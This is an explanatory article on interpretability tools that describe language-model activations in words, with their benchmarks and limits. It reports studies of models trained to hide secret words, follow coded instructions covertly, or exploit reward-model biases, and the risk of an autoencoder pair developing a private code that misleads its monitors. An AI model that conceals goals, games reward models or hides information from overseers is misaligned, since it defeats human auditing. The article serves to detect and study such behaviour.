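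## Can a language model be trained to explain the insides of other models?

With preference training, researchers must still choose what to measure for each problem. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, could reduce this work. Once it is trained, researchers can ask it about an activation in plain English instead of designing a probe or a patching experiment for every question. Most verbalizers start as a copy of the subject model, the model they explain.

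### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers for four subject models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. To use an oracle, a researcher runs the subject on some text and records its residual stream vectors at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the layer's number, one placeholder token for each vector, and a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, each recorded vector *v* is added to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

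$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* and adds the result to *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the oracle adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). The oracle can therefore accept vectors of any length, including the difference between two activations. Replacing *h* instead of adding to it made the activations grow too large during training.

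Training used about a million examples of three tasks:

- **Hidden instructions:** the oracle answers questions about instructions that the subject received, such as to talk like a pirate.
- **Classification:** it answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets.
- **Context prediction:** it predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. This needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

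Karvonen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Training on more tasks usually improved the results, even on tests quite different from those tasks.

Three of the four main tests used models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best specialised white-box method. In another test, which used a version of Llama that follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The specialised methods used pipelines that researchers had tuned by hand for each task. The oracle needed a single question, although Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions for each test and used the better one.

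A simple black-box method was also competitive. It starts the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

The last test was to work out how fine-tuning had changed a model, for example by teaching it to give risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, a kind of input it had never seen in training. The oracle and a specialised method that needs about 100 trial runs to tune both averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning.

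### Explanations that must rebuild the activation

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples with known answers, but researchers rarely know what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need such examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both copied from the subject model. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one that produced *h*, then applies a learned linear map and offset.

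The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original:

$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Gradients cannot flow back through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary gradient descent.

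Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 10 and the average squared reconstruction error is 3, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

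Untrained copies of the subject wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts and trained both models on the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one causal check, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to write the second. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the researchers call the steering successful only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

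### Auditing with explanations

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the auditors to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. It's hard to see what question they could have asked an oracle to get this lead.

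A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The biases came from a fabricated academic study in its training data. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Those with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

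NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the fabricated study was easy to find. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, but those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Auditors who don't already know the answer may not know which layer to choose.

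The explanations also contain many false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends.

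NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the initial training on summaries. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to explain in full.

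### Reconstruction and preference as rewards

Human preference rewards plausible explanations even if they are not faithful. Reconstruction instead rewards text that carries information about the activation, even if nobody can understand it. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep the explanations readable.

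The two models could also develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a high reconstruction score cannot guarantee that readers learn the truth. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog", and the reconstructor swapped the words back, the score would be unchanged but every reader would be misled. Denamganaï also cites an experiment that trained an NLA to start from implausible explanations. Its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but judges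 found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version.

A reward could combine the two signals, with people judging only whether the text is clear. That would help with garbled writing but not with the swapped animals, because the misleading version is just as clear.

### One decoder for several families

A verbalizer copied from one model depends on that model's coordinates, though it can still work after small changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic released for four open models. These NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. Given the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original's, the NLAs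 recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests transfer between families directly. It uses Qwen3-4B as a shared verbalizer, or decoder, to explain activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. An adapter turns one activation into a series of vectors that Qwen processes as if they were tokens. The adapter only has to produce vectors Qwen can use, whereas the learned maps between models discussed earlier have to reproduce the target model's own activations.

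In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to help an unchanged Qwen reconstruct the text that led to the activation. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to Qwen learn to answer about 950,000 questions on passages of up to 64 tokens. Each combination of subject model and layer has its own adapter.

The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning.

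| Model that reads Llama's activations | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with an adapter | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as an Activation Oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-4B, training only a new adapter | 0.257 | 0.346 |

Llama reads its own activations better than Qwen3-4B reads them, by 0.012 on ROUGE-L and 0.010 on BERTScore, but Qwen3-4B is half Llama's size. With a Qwen model about as large as Llama, the ROUGE-L gap shrinks to 0.003, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen does better than Llama. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which are about the same size, showed no clear difference in reading Gemma's activations. On this evidence, the size of the model reading the activations matters at least as much as its family.

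The last row shows that reusing the question-answering weights Qwen learned from its own activations, and training only a new adapter for Llama, lowers accuracy somewhat. Reusing weights learned from Llama to explain Qwen did not reduce the scores. A shared decoder can also take less compute to train. One pass through both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 33.6 for a 12-billion-parameter model that read its own activations.

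However, matching a model's reading of itself is a low standard, because the answers are often wrong. In a sample of answers to factual questions, two AI judges found that 64–70% got the topic at least partly right, but only 24–30% got the details at least partly right. For example, when a passage reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, the answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp.

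### Does the answer come from the activation?

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested public oracles on a range of safety-relevant tasks and found them of little use, though there was some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training. According to the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and the oracles confidently made up details when pushed to be specific.

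Many apparent successes also had simpler explanations. Oracles learn to predict the tokens around an activation, so they can recover the nearby text and paraphrase it, a problem called text inversion. An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from what it has already learned.

Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence that oracles can do more than this. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's knowledge contained the answers. Oracles for the open models correctly named details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the Claude oracle reached 35%. The oracles therefore extracted some information from the activations, but they were too unreliable for an auditor to trust a single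 answer.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) responds to the criticism by training oracles on text that the subject model wrote and on tasks that the oracle cannot solve by text inversion. This made the oracles somewhat less vague and less likely to make things up. In the online announcement, the researchers call the gains in capability "marginal" but say that the new oracles are much easier to use. They also released a set of tests, AObench, which could help address the complaint that nobody knows how well oracles work.

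### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a model's own activations were worse at finding that model's secrets than oracles trained on other models' activations. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those versions' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding the same word.

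Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the oracles contained the information but didn't express it in their answers, possibly because every training example contained a trace of the word, so the trace never helped the oracle choose between answers. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* similarly reports that oracles that started as copies of a model with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. An auditor would therefore want to start from a copy made before the behaviour appeared, but some behaviours emerge during pretraining, so there may be no clean earlier version.

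Anthropic's NLA for the reward-model test also started as a copy of the misaligned model, yet it revealed the cause. NLAs may be less vulnerable because their reward covers everything in the activation, whereas an oracle learns to answer particular questions. But the models and behaviours differed, so a fair test would train both tools on the same models.

### Tests that a transcript can solve

Many of the tests used on these tools cover information that a reader could learn from the text. For instance, the questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are about the passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track training. Such tests measure how much information an explanation preserves, but they do not show that it adds anything to the text.

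Denamganaï measured how much survives. For about 95 conversations on each of two subject models, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. Various judges then tried to pick the true account. Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï first measured each judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the improvement in score with the right evidence, divided by the gap between the first score and a perfect score. If a judge scores 0.60 with the wrong evidence and 0.65 with the right evidence, the gain is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%.

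An AI judge that read the transcript gained 92–100%. With NLA explanations instead, it gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With an oracle's answers it gained 19%, though the oracle received only a general request that did not specify which claims were in dispute. The NLA explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. These results, like the false details in Anthropic's own tests, suggest that verbalizers capture the topic but lose the specifics.

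Denamganaï also tested whether each method could reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript could not show. Denamganaï established the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe trained for this question found the information in the activation and clearly outperformed the general tools. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little from them or from the output of an oracle or the logit lens.

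### Searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether training a verbalizer is necessary at all. Their alternative, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. To explain a new activation, an AI agent retrieves the most similar stored ones and reads their texts. If many are about music, it averages their activations to get a music direction *u* of length 1 and removes that direction from the activation *a*:

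$$a'=a-(a\cdot u)\,u$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The agent, which never sees the original text, then searches again with what is left and may find a second theme.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an Activation Oracle and a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | HARP | Activation Oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, against all negative examples (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
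| Detecting a concept, against closely related text (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding a Taboo model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle scored 80% on secret words, whereas Karvonen and colleagues reported 21% on the same Taboo models. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a single activation from each prompt, which suits this task, and also accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the test has the same name.

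HARP needed only one search to find most of the secret words. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that sparse autoencoders and oracles behave like compressed copies of their training data, and that keeping the data works about as well. HARP did badly on summaries of US legislation until they added some legal documents to its data, whereas the trained tools would have needed retraining.

Some of the comparisons give HARP an advantage. In the detection test, it could use the strongest response at any token, while the oracle received one average over the whole text. HARP also needs several calls to a language model for each answer, and its linear tools would miss information that a model stores non-linearly. Still, the results set a useful standard, because if a verbalizer can't beat a search through stored examples, its results don't show that training taught it anything more.

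### What each new model still requires

None of these tools needs a new analysis for each question, but all of them need work for each model.

| Tool | For a new model | For a new layer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | Fine-tune a copy of the model | Nothing, if training covered that depth |
| NLA | Train a verbalizer and a reconstructor | Train both again |
| Shared decoder | Train an adapter | Train another adapter |
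| HARP | Record a database of activations | Record another database |

Someone also has to choose a suitable vector. All four tools read the residual stream, so they should be able to read a Mamba model's too. There appear to be no published tests of verbalizers on Mamba, RWKV or diffusion language models, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* limits its claims to transformers. Testing them would take fairly little work, since the shared decoder needs only recorded activations and a new adapter.

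Other parts of these architectures would need more design work. The recurrent state in Gated DeltaNet is a matrix, so researchers would have to decide how to turn it into vectors that fit an oracle's placeholder. For a diffusion model, they would have to choose which denoising steps to record and whether to treat masked positions separately, as they do for sparse autoencoders.

Oracles and NLAs in their present form cannot explain image or protein models, because a copy of such a model cannot answer questions in English. A shared decoder might work, since its adapters follow designs that already connect image models to language models. But its first training stage only teaches it to reconstruct the input, which for a protein is the sequence of amino acids. To train it to explain more, researchers would need biologists to describe what the sequences do.
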